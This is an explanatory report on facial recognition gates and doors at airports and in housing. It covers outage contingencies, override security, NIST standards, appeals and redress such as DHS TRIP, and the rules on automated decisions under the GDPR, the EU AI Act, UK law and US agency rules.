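On the evening of 7 May 2024, a lost network connection shut down passport gates across the UK, along with the staffed desks that normally take the people the gates refuse, according to Parallel Parliament. Officers switched to laptops that did not depend on the network. Service returned soon after midnight, more than four hours after the failure.

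The Independent called it the second failure in two weeks, after one in late May 2023. Lord Sharpe told the House of Lords that each had a different cause. In this case, part of the network that directs traffic in the data centres ran out of capacity after a series of changes meant to modernise it.

In the Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament, the border minister, Tom Pursglove, said the government's technical team responded within six minutes and the contingency plan for the airports began within an hour. Border Force called in officers from other duties and staff handed out water, but many passengers still waited two to three hours. Pursglove said the contingency plans had worked. They kept the security checks going, whereas the EU's suspensions let officers skip the biometric ones, but a three-hour wait is a poor result for passengers.

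The failure could have been worse if it had happened at a busier time than a Tuesday evening in early May, or if the 12 flights that landed at Glasgow just after the fix had arrived before it. If gates normally handle 90 percent of eligible passengers, closing them means that ten times as many of those passengers need a desk. No government will pay that many officers to stand by every day, so the realistic answer is a reserve of trained people from other jobs. Border Force will have to keep those people in practice as it moves officers away from routine checks.

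The laptops helped because they did not use the network that had failed. But if a remote attendant's intercom uses the same internet connection as the face scanner, the tenant loses both when that connection goes down.

### Do overrides let impostors in?

An impostor who thinks a human is easier to fool than the software will fail the face scan on purpose to get sent to one. Wearing a scarf over the chin may be enough to fail the scan.

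If the software accepts an impostor with probability *p* and the human check does so with probability *q*, an impostor who asks for help after a refusal gets in with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 14 percent, the share of fraudulent photos that the Sydney passport officers accepted, the total is 14.01 percent. Software that accepted a tenth as many impostors would reduce it only to 14.001 percent. Paying for more accurate software therefore gives the owner almost no extra protection against an impostor who is willing to ask for help.

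Staff may also have little reason to be careful. A thorough check takes the gate agent time, and Grother and colleagues observe that the airline suffers no consequences if somebody boards in place of a visa-holder who wants to stay in the country.

Discretion can be unfair too. Software applies the same threshold to everybody, even if it makes more errors with some groups than others, but a guard can hold each person to a different standard. The guard might let in one tenant who seems to belong and question another because of their race, accent or clothes. This would most affect the people whom the software recognises poorly, since they face the guard most often. Some officials may also sell overrides, as workers in India's rural employment programme have alleged.

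These are good reasons to design the override carefully, but abolishing it would do far more harm to people entitled to enter. Suppose impostors make 100 of a million attempts, and the system wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other attempts. The second row below uses the Sydney officers' error rates. The third adds a hypothetical second check, such as a question about the booking or a call to the tenant's flat, that stops four in five of the remaining impostors and one in 50 of the remaining entitled people.

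| After a refusal | Entitled people still kept out | Impostors let in |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 10,000 | almost none |
| Staff compare faces | 600 | 14 |
| Staff compare faces and make a second check | about 790 | 3 |

With the second check, staff would help more than 3,000 entitled people for every impostor they let in. Most apartment building owners would probably accept that. An airline might not, depending on what the three impostors could do on board, though it has other safeguards, such as counting its passengers.

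The calculation assumes that the number of impostors stays at 100. If word spreads that the staff are easy to fool, more impostors will come, and a refused person will be less likely to be entitled to enter. The second check matters most in that case, because it does not depend on the same judgement about the face.

Before cameras, the manual check was the only check. Grother and colleagues point out that a stowaway could then board with a lost or stolen boarding pass. A camera with a human fallback improves on this because it stops impostors who don't dare to talk to staff, but by less than the software's accuracy suggests.

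Owners can test whether staff let the wrong people through and whether they treat some groups worse than others. NIST recommends regular independent tests of anti-fraud measures, and requires identity services to have controls against staff who collude with applicants. An airport could send testers to the desk with borrowed documents to see how many get through. It could also send testers of different races and ages who are entitled to pass, have them fail the scan on purpose, and compare how long each has to wait. The second test would be more informative than the log alone, which might show that staff turned away more people from one group, but not whether those people carried the same documents as everyone else.

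The security objection is strongest against overrides based on a glance at the face or a convincing story. Where one impostor could do great harm, the owner should require stronger evidence, such as a fingerprint, and accept that some people with a right to enter will wait longer. Someone still has to be there to check it.

### What NIST's guidelines require

NIST wrote the 2025 guidelines, SP 800-63-4, for online services, mainly those of US federal agencies. They do not specifically address entry to buildings, though NIST says organisations can apply the processes there where appropriate. Private companies and state and local governments may choose to use them, so the guidelines do not themselves oblige a landlord or airline to do anything. They show what a careful standards body considers reasonable.

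When a service compares a face with an identity document to establish who someone is, NIST requires a false non-match rate (how often the software rejects the right person) of no more than 1 in 100. For later logins, NIST only recommends a rate below 5 percent. In both cases, the software may match no more than one pair of strangers in 10,000.

The looser limit makes sense online, where people can try again or use another login method. It would be too high for a front door without a good fallback, because a tenant who comes home twice a day could be refused 36 times a year.

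The rules for establishing identity also require that no group defined by sex, age or skin tone have an error rate more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate. If 0.6 percent of all users fail to match, for example, no group's rate may exceed 0.75 percent. A system that often fails to match teenagers could break this rule even if its overall error rate were very low. Services must also test their systems in conditions much like actual use and publish the results, which few operators of gates and doors do now.

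NIST's strictest rule for people the software fails requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative at login. When someone is establishing their identity, services must have a written procedure for errors, but NIST only recommends that it include a trusted referee. Services must also offer redress that is easy to find and use, and check whether it solves people's problems. The volume on establishing identity sets no deadline for redress, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to apply it to a gate.

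Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* reports that ATARC, a US non-profit, has written a guide to adopting the guidelines, including their rules on redress. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for checking compliance. A landlord or airport could write the relevant parts into its vendor contract and add its own time limit.

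### Which options suit which entrance

Every entrance needs at least one override that works without facial recognition and one that works without the network. A single method, such as a mechanical key, can meet both requirements.

| Option | Airport gate | Staffed lobby | Unstaffed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided retry | Two or three tries, then an agent | Two or three tries, then the guard | Two or three tries, then a key or call button |
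| Second stored photo | Use several official photos where they exist | Guard takes one after confirming who the tenant is | Office takes one the next day |
| Key or code | Boarding pass, together with a passport | Fob for every tenant | Essential, with a mechanical key for power cuts |
| Document check | Main fallback | Useful with a current tenant list | Only by video |
| Remote attendant | Extra help with difficult cases | Cover for the guard's breaks | Needed for carers and others without keys |
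| On-site staff | Essential throughout boarding | Main fallback | Usually too expensive |
| Optional face entry | Keep a staffed lane open | Let tenants use a fob instead | Keep an ordinary lock on the same door |

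## Appeals after a refusal

An appeal cannot replace an override, because by the time anyone reads it, the passenger has missed the flight or the tenant has spent the night elsewhere. Even an airline that settled every appeal within a week, which would be unusually fast, could not help a passenger whose gate closes in ten minutes.

An appeal after a refusal can get the cause fixed before the next trip and win compensation for any losses it caused. Appeals also reveal patterns that staff miss. An agent who lets two passengers through after failed scans one evening may not see a problem, but someone who reads 30 complaints about the same gate, all from around 6 p.m., will suspect that sunlight is interfering with the camera.

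People who got through after an override should be able to appeal too. If a misspelt name keeps a passenger's photo out of the gallery, an agent can let them through, but the scan will probably fail again on their next flight.

### From the refusal to the remedy

Suppose a gate fails to match a passenger's face, the agent doubts the passport, and the plane leaves without the passenger. The passenger first needs to know that the face scan failed, and why, because "no stored photo", "picture too dark" and "score too low" call for different corrections. US airlines receive only "match" or "no match", so gate agents could pass on a reason only if CBP, the US border agency, added one. An operator may want to withhold why it suspected a fake face, since the details would help attackers, but telling a passenger that it has no photo of them would reveal little that an attacker could use.

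The passenger also needs a reference number that a reviewer can use to find the right log entry. CBP's system already returns a similar code with each result. According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), this code combines the booking's record locator with a sequence number valid only for that airline and flight. A slip of paper with the code, the gate and the time would be enough.

Once a passenger appeals, the operator has to keep whatever records it still holds about the refusal. The reviewer should not be the agent who made the first decision or report to that agent's manager. A reviewer who looks only at the same two pictures tends to repeat the first mistake, so the reviewer also needs other evidence, such as the passport and the check-in record. An appeal also gives the reviewer time to compare the faces before learning what the software decided, a precaution that is hard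 to take at a gate.

If the refusal was wrong, the operator replaces the photo or corrects the record in every copy. Updating the photo in the landlord's office does not help if the door still uses the old template.

The operator then has to confirm that the correction works at the actual gate or door. A few successful scans prove little, because a tenant whom the system refuses on 16 percent of attempts would still pass three times in a row 59 percent of the time. Sixty entries over the following month are a much better test, because at the old rate the system would refuse about ten of them. A traveller may not be back for a year, so the record should include a note for staff to check the result on the next trip.

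The last step is the remedy, which might be a new ticket and a hotel bill for the passenger, or the lost pay for a suspended courier. An airline could easily blame the border agency for having no photo, and the agency could just as easily blame the airline because its employee made the decision. Unless they agree in advance who pays first, the passenger will have to argue with both.

### What to keep and what to delete

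The best evidence about a failed match is usually the photo the camera took, which is also what privacy advocates most want the operator to delete. CBP deletes a US citizen's photo as soon as it has confirmed their citizenship, and within 12 hours at most. It keeps other travellers' photos in its matching service for up to 14 days. Airlines must delete their copies as soon as they have sent them to CBP. Deleting photos quickly leaves fewer to steal, which matters because one of CBP's biometric pilots had a cybersecurity incident in 2019.

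This means that by Saturday lunchtime, a US citizen refused on Friday evening has no photo to use in an appeal. DHS's *Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP)*, a schedule for destroying records, sets a retention period for complaint records of seven years from the end of the year in which the complaint is closed. Foreign travellers have less privacy but possibly better evidence, because CBP also sends their photos to a central DHS database, which keeps certain records for up to 75 years.

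An operator can ease the conflict by keeping a log entry without the image. The entry would give the time, the gate, the score, the threshold, the software version and the reason for the refusal. It could show that a passenger scored 44 when the gate required 50, but not whether glare or a different face caused the low score. A few measurements, such as the picture's brightness and the angle of the head, would help distinguish the two causes. The entry should also identify the stored photo that the software used, since the passport office will probably still have it. The log still records where somebody was and when, so it needs its own deletion date.

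Another option is to keep pictures only of refusals. On a flight of 420 passengers with a 2 percent refusal rate, that means about eight pictures instead of 420. The operator could delete them after 30 days unless the person appeals. But people whom the software recognises poorly would be refused most often, so their faces would also be stored most often. Letting each refused person ask for immediate deletion would be fairer.

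The operator could also send the picture to the person's phone and keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the picture would change the hash, so a reviewer could check that the person's copy was genuine. This wouldn't help someone who has no phone or who deletes the picture. For most gates and doors, keeping a log entry and storing refusal pictures for a month seems the better compromise.

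### The CBP Information Center and DHS TRIP

Under the 2025 US border regulation, travelers can complain about a failed match to the CBP Information Center or the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). DHS makes the optimistic claim that these routes "allow any errors, if they occur, to be rectified".

To appeal, travellers first have to find out where to complain. Some members of the public asked the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to put a contact for complaints on every sign, but it replied that signs have limited space. The signs direct travellers to the biometrics website of US Customs and Border Protection, which links to the DHS website, which has the form for the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Some airports also have signs or leaflets with the contact details.

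The Information Center mainly takes questions and complaints. When someone contacts it about a watchlist problem, the Center may resolve the issue, refer it to another DHS office or send the person to TRIP, according to GAO's 2025 report *Terrorist Watchlist*.

A traveller can also ask CBP to amend a record under the Privacy Act. This is probably the best way to correct a misspelt name or a wrong photo, but the act mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents, and most people who must be scanned are foreign visitors. The border regulation gave an email address for these requests, but three days before the regulation took effect, DHS (2025) announced that it would generally stop accepting Privacy Act requests by email, fax or post, so travellers will usually need to use its website.

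TRIP opened in 2007, and TSA runs it. The law behind it requires a "timely and fair process" for people delayed or kept off a flight because the authorities wrongly identified them as a threat. People can use the form for a wider range of complaints, including any delay in boarding or entering the country. DHS estimates that the form takes half an hour to complete, and applicants must also send a copy of an identity document.

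TRIP's main tools are for people whom the authorities mistake for somebody on the terrorist watchlist. TSA adds them to a Cleared List, and they can get a seven-digit redress number to enter when they book flights. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) found that the Cleared List worked nearly 100 percent of the time. CBP can also create a record so that its officers don't send the traveller for extra screening.

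A redress number does not help a camera match a passenger's face to a bad passport photo. TRIP can pass the case to CBP or to the DHS office that manages biometric records, so a correction is possible, but neither DHS nor GAO reports how many photos have been corrected this way.

US citizens, nationals and permanent residents submitted roughly 20,000 inquiries to TRIP between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 of them, or 1.5 percent, concerned the watchlist. The others included complaints from people whom screeners had picked at random. GAO does not say how many were about face scans.

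The authorities changed nothing in 171 of the 289 watchlist cases. They removed 88 people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive category and found that 21 had never been on the list. About four in ten cases ended in a change or a finding of mistaken identity, which is a good argument for having an appeal process.

### Slow answers and few reasons

DHS (2010) put the median time to close a TRIP case at 64 days, including time spent waiting for applicants' documents. In the 2014 fiscal year, the programme cut its target for the average case from 93 days to 78, according to GAO. People who appealed against the outcome had been waiting about 276 days on average, and DHS set a target of 92 days for these appeals.

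These figures are old, and cases may move faster or slower now. In its 2025 audit, GAO recommended that the agencies set overall time limits for watchlist inquiries, which suggests that they still had none. By August 2025, the agencies had fully carried out one of the audit's 24 recommendations.

DHS expects about 26,000 requests a year and counts ten full-time TSA employees to handle them, which comes to 48 minutes of staff time per request. Other agencies do part of the work, but a reviewer who has to find an old photo, compare faces and follow up on a correction could spend that long on a single case.

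Reviewers have criticised the programme almost from the start. The DHS Office of Inspector General audited it in *Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* (2009), which is public in redacted form. The ACLU, which campaigns for civil liberties, summarised the audit in *Department Of Homeland Security Inspector General Report Underscores Flaws In System* as finding that most travellers got little or no relief. A later staff report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Mislabeled as a Threat*, found that the process "does not provide actionable information or assistance" and that DHS generally does not tell travellers why they received extra screening.

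Secrecy is easier to defend for watchlists than for failed face matches. PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), from a federal privacy watchdog, acknowledges that people struggle to contest a listing without seeing the classified evidence, but disclosing it might expose an informant. A failed face match seldom involves anything so sensitive. Usually the photo was missing or too dark, and a traveller who is told this can do something about it. TRIP's reluctance to give reasons therefore makes it a poor model for face-match appeals.

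A separate PCLOB report in May 2025 urged TSA and DHS to set up procedures for complaints about facial recognition, with enough staff and money to provide redress, according to HSToday's *PCLOB Releases Oversight Report on TSA's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The recommendation carries less weight than a decision of the full board. The staff wrote the report, and Beth Williams, the only member left after President Trump fired the other three, released it without a board vote, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

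For now, a traveller whose scans keep failing should write down the date, flight and gate, and ask US Customs and Border Protection to correct the record. If officers also keep taking the traveller aside for questioning, it is worth applying to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) as well.

### A tenant's hearing and a data protection complaint

US public housing has a better procedure for individual disputes, at least on paper. Federal rules require each housing agency to run a grievance process. A tenant the door keeps refusing would first complain to the agency's office, which must discuss the problem and give its proposed answer and reasons in writing. If that doesn't settle the matter, the tenant can ask for a hearing.

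The hearing officer must be impartial and cannot be the person who made the decision or one of their subordinates. Before the hearing, the tenant can examine the relevant documents, which should include the entry log. The agency cannot rely on a document it refused to show. The officer gives a written decision with reasons, which normally binds the agency.

A hearing officer could plausibly order the agency to give the tenant a fob. But tenants cannot use the hearing process to change policy, such as by having the scanner removed for everyone. The process also covers only public housing. At a privately owned building such as Knickerbocker Village, a tenant would have to complain to the landlord and then, in most cases, go to court.

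In the European Union, a refused person can complain to the national data protection authority, which has wider powers over the system. The person normally begins by asking the operator for a copy of their data, including the log entry and any picture. The operator generally has a month to reply. An operator that deletes pictures after a day may have none left to send, so the person should ask immediately and tell the operator not to delete anything.

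Complaining to the authority is free, and the authority must report on progress or the outcome within three months. It can order the operator to correct the data or stop scanning faces, which would help everyone who uses the door. It cannot award compensation, so someone who wants money may have to sue. It is also unlikely to get a tenant a key within days, which a housing office could do after one conversation.

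### Figures an operator should publish

Outsiders cannot judge a system by its appeals alone, because many refused people never complain. In an invented example, two landlords each have 1,000 tenants and record the same number of refusals in a year, counting a refusal only if the person's last try also failed.

| Figure for one year | Landlord A | Landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals after the last try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
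| Overrides | 970 | 700 |
| Median time to entry | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to entry for the slowest 10 percent | over 5 minutes | over 3 hours |
| Tenants refused more than ten times | 2 | 40 |
| Appeals received | 30 | 3 |
| Appeals upheld | 24 | 1 |

Landlord B's other figures are worse than Landlord A's, even though it received a tenth as many complaints. At B's doors, 300 refusals ended without an override, about 100 refusals led to a wait of more than three hours, and 40 tenants have a problem that nobody has fixed. B's tenants probably don't know how to appeal, or don't expect it to help. Landlord A upheld 80 percent of its appeals, which shows that its staff or software made mistakes and that its reviewers were willing to admit them.

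Time to entry should run from the first failed scan until the person gets in by any route, including a spare key. The operator should separately report people who never got in, because leaving them out would make the waits look shorter.

Repeat refusals are hard to count because a door that searches a gallery of faces has no name to record when it finds no match. The name has to come from the override log or from the fob the tenant used instead. In a small building, neighbours could easily guess who the tenant with 117 refusals is, so a landlord should combine the figures from several buildings before publishing them.

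Staff sometimes override a refusal and let in an impostor, so an override does not prove that the refusal was wrongful. Upheld appeals are better evidence, but they come only from people who chose to complain. An operator could also have an independent reviewer examine a random sample of all refusals each year, whether or not anyone appealed. If 190 out of 200 were wrongful, the public would know that about 95 percent of that year's refusals were wrongful, give or take three points.

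## When the law requires a human decision

When a face scan wrongly refuses someone in Europe, Britain or the United States, that person can often get a human to look at the refusal, but few laws require the human to act before the plane leaves. The right to human review depends mainly on how serious the refusal is under European data protection law, but on the kind of system under the EU's AI rules.

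### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to a refusal at a gate only if the refusal meets both conditions.

The first condition depends on how people were involved in the decision. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A guard who can only repeat what the screen shows would not count. In the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the staff review Uber relied on was little more than symbolic.

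The second condition depends on the consequences. The GDPR gives two examples: the automatic rejection of an online loan application and recruitment without human involvement. Under the authorities' guidelines, significance also depends on whether the effect is prolonged and whether the decision excludes somebody, so the length of the wait matters. A "no match" is probably significant if it keeps a tenant out all night, but hardly significant if an officer clears it up in 30 seconds.

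Article 22 allows an automated decision in three situations: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The rule is stricter for faces, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that identifies people. A fully automated decision with significant effects can use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A landlord therefore can't rely on the lease and, without such a law, needs each tenant's explicit consent, which is valid only if the tenant was free to say no.

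### The SCHUFA ruling

At many gates one organisation runs the face match and another deals with the passenger, so it is not obvious which of them makes the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), faced a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency that calculated the score. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

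The court disagreed. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the order as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The court sent the case back to Germany for a judge to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice.

The duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. So an operator could not defend an unlawful gate by pointing out that no passenger had objected.

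Suppose a European airport copied the US arrangement, in which a central service returns "match" or "no match" and an airline's gate agent acts on the result. If agents nearly always turned away passengers with no match, the central service would arguably be making the decision and would owe those passengers the safeguards. This is an inference, because the ruling concerned credit scores, but the reasoning fits well. The court was concerned partly that a lender cannot explain a score it did not calculate, and a gate agent who sees only "no match" cannot explain that result either.

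An override log could show how strongly staff draw on the face match result. In the SCHUFA case, the German court found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If agents check the passports of 100 passengers the system refused and board 98 of them, the face match clearly does not determine who boards. If a guard turns away 60 of 100 people the system refused, most of whom are tenants, the result largely determines who gets into the building.

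### A staffed gate, a locked home and an optional lane

Article 22 adds little at a passport gate with an officer beside it. The officer makes a new decision with the passport in hand, and most people are delayed by less than a minute. Border law already protects travellers more. Under the Schengen Borders Code, the rules for Europe's shared external border, only a legally empowered authority can refuse a visitor entry. It must give its reasons, and the visitor can appeal. A closed gate therefore sends the visitor to an officer but does not legally refuse entry.

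That changes if no officer is present, as at the gates in Indonesia. A European gate that left a traveller waiting for three hours would in effect have made a decision, although an authority might call the delay a staffing problem.

A locked home entrance is the clearest case for Article 22. If the system rejects a tenant who has no key, and nobody answers the intercom, the decision is fully automated, and being locked out overnight is surely a significant effect. Under the SCHUFA reading, the landlord is breaking the law unless an exception applies. Consent is the only plausible exception, and a tenant with no other way into the building can hardly have consented freely.

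If every tenant has a fob, their consent to facial recognition is much more convincing, but a refusal then delays them by only a few seconds, which is too minor for Article 22 to apply. The right to human intervention therefore matters most in buildings without fobs, where the whole system is probably unlawful. It gives tenants there good grounds to demand a key, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will come to let them in at 3 a.m.

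An airline's optional facial recognition lane usually falls outside Article 22, because a passenger rejected by the camera can use the ordinary lane and loses only a few minutes. If the ordinary lane is closed and the passenger misses the flight, the effect is significant. The airline could still argue that the decision was not solely automated, because a manager chose to close the lane. The passenger may do better to argue that their consent to the scan was not freely given.

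### The European board's opinion on airports

The French data protection authority noticed that European airports were testing very different face recognition designs, and asked the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of EU data protection authorities, for a common view. The Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) mainly concerns where the passenger's template is stored. It covers security checkpoints, bag drops, boarding and lounges, but not border control or children, and it does not assess Article 22.

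| Where the template is stored | Type of matching | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| In an airport database, encrypted with a key that only the passenger holds | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards and a justified storage period |
| In an airport database, with the airport holding the keys, typically for 48 hours | One-to-many | Not compatible with the GDPR |
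| In a cloud, with the airline holding the keys, possibly for as long as the passenger has an account | One-to-many | Not compatible with the GDPR |

The board rejected the last two designs because a breach could expose every passenger's face and identity, and because airports can speed up queues almost as well in less intrusive ways. An airline that ran a boarding gallery like the American one for convenience alone would be going against this advice.

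This should help passengers slightly, since one-to-one matching rejects fewer of the right people at the same level of security. But the passenger also has to show a code on a phone or a sheet of paper, which adds a new way the check can fail. The board asks operators to plan for passengers who lose access to their codes.

Its examples of suitable safeguards also include human intervention to deal with false rejections and technical problems, trained staff, and "viable alternatives or back-up solutions" for people whom the camera wrongly rejects. An operator may choose other safeguards that work equally well. None of the examples has a time limit. The closest thing to one is the board's view that consent is not free if passengers who decline face "significantly longer delays". This indirectly benefits passengers whom the camera rejects, because they use the same ordinary lane as those who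 decline.

To avoid filming people who have not consented, the board suggests physically separating the face lanes from the others. If an airport does this carelessly, a passenger whose scan fails at the front of the face lane might have to start again at the back of another queue. A gap in the barrier, with a staff member to wave people through, would solve this.

The board also considers a face check excessive where nobody has to verify passengers' identity. National rules on this differ, and in some countries an airline only has to see a boarding pass. Adding face recognition there would create wrongful refusals where passengers previously didn't have to prove who they were.

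### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One of these duties is human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a "safe state". For a front door, somebody has to decide whether a safe state means locked or unlocked.

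An operator who met these requirements would avoid many of the failures described in earlier sections. But Article 14 concerns what the overseer can do, and it does not let a refused person demand that the overseer do it. The requirement that systems be effectively overseen "during the period in which they are in use" is a fair argument against leaving the control room empty at night, but it doesn't set a time limit for answering the call button.

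A gate operator can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer make the real decision. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines*, a law firm's summary, the officer's involvement does not affect whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act, because a human's presence does not change the system's purpose.

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An introductory passage of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people can come from different organisations, that one can be the system's operator, and that the check should not cause unnecessary delay.

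The rule helps people whom a camera mistakes for somebody on a watchlist. It does little for someone stuck at a locked gate, because the system has not identified them and there is no identification for two people to confirm. If the rule did cover boarding by face, staff would have to confirm every successful match twice, which would mean 840 checks on a flight of 420 passengers before anyone could board.

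The two-person check also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception removes only the second person, and the general duty of human oversight still applies to a high-risk border system. This is understandable at a busy border, but errors there can have serious consequences, and officers comparing faces make many mistakes.

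### Which gates and doors are high-risk

The act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, a passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in the passport's chip is not a remote identification system, but it becomes one if it also searches a criminal database for the traveller's face.

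The draft also excludes many one-to-many systems, though the exclusion's wording suggests a narrower scope. A power plant door that searches a database of authorised staff is outside the category, and so is a home entrance that scans residents who agreed to register and knowingly present themselves. The Commission reasons that these people take an active part by stepping up to a sensor to get in, whereas people who are only told about a camera do not.

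It applies the same reasoning to a corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk to a concert without stopping. In that example, security staff or automatic doors remove anyone the system does not recognise. This would include a registered visitor with a bad photo, and the high-risk category would not protect that person.

The Commission's examples for remote identification don't include boarding galleries. The closest are the corridor and a metro entrance where passengers use their faces as tickets, and neither counts as remote identification. An airline's boarding gate probably doesn't either, if passengers knowingly stop in front of a camera. A gallery built from government photos is harder to classify because the passengers never registered for it. But they still present themselves at the gate, and active involvement in the scan seems to be the deciding factor.

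The answer changes if a border authority, or someone acting on its behalf, runs the search. The act has a separate high-risk category for systems that recognise or identify people for border control, which excludes only the verification of travel documents. The Commission's example is a live face search at a border crossing that returns "identity hits" to an operator. The category depends on a system's purpose rather than its location, so a camera at a departure gate could be outside the high-risk rules when it speeds up boarding and inside them when it records who has left the country. Britain's passport-free gates would be strong candidates for this category if they were in the EU.

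The case for excluding doors and optional gates rests on the act's assumption that verification has a minor effect on people's rights compared with remote identification. That assumption is reasonable if the main danger is surveillance, since a door that scans a willing resident reveals much less than a camera that follows a crowd. It is weaker if the danger is exclusion, because the Commission justifies strict rules for remote systems partly by the risk that inaccurate results will discriminate by age, ethnicity or disability, and a tenant whom the door keeps refusing has that problem every day.

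The guidelines are a draft. They are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Only the EU's courts can settle what the act means.

### What applies now and what was postponed

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no operator of a face-scanning gate in the EU has to comply with Article 14 or the two-person check.

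A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model counts as on the market from the date its first unit went on sale. If a company sells one unit of a camera system in early 2027, a private operator could install another unit of the same unchanged model in 2032 without owing any of the new duties. AI components of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.

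The act also contains a right to an explanation, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the operator what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The postponement did not mention Article 86, but it delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so anyone invoking the article before December 2027 should expect an argument about whether it applies yet.

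The GDPR's rules on consent, security and automated decisions already apply to face scans, including those that the AI Act leaves out. For most people refused at a European door or boarding gate, the GDPR is the more useful law.

### Britain's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles, in force since February 2026, that let organisations make many more significant decisions automatically. Organisations no longer need consent, a contract or a specific law to do this, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

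This relaxation mostly does not extend to face scans, because the UK kept close to the old restrictions for specially protected data, which includes biometric data used for identification. An operator needs either explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have legal authority. A British landlord with a face-scanning door is in much the same position as one in France.

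The act defines a "solely" automated decision more clearly, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. They could require that a reviewer have evidence besides the face and be able to open the gate, but leaving the definition to them creates a risk that they will accept a much weaker check.

Since June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. People can bring claims under equality law too, as Manjang did against Uber Eats.

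### US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. For those uses, an agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give affected people access to "timely" human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

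Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical work. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. Small pilots can also be exempt under certain conditions.

The memo binds agencies such as CBP and TSA. It does not bind airlines acting for themselves, private landlords or local housing agencies.

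The Department of Homeland Security classifies its own systems and publishes an inventory of them. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes one-to-many biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which could include the search at a boarding gate. The department could argue that a departure gate isn't publicly accessible because it lies beyond security, or that the match isn't a principal basis for the decision because the gate agent checks the passport. The presumption doesn't cover one-to-one gates like those in Charlotte, though the general test still could.

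Under the second argument, the better the human fallback looks on paper, the easier it is to classify the system as low-impact, and then the memo no longer requires the fallback. An agency that relied on this argument should have to show how often and how quickly gate agents actually overrule the match. Even if the system is classified as high-impact, the protection "timely" offers depends on how the agency interprets the word. The border programme's existing complaint routes took months at the last published count.

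### Housing and disability law in the United States

For American tenants, discrimination law is usually more useful. The Fair Housing Act covers nearly all housing, public or private, and prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which includes having children. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Can my landlord require me to use facial recognition* advises that a biometric system may break this law if it creates more barriers for one protected group than for others.

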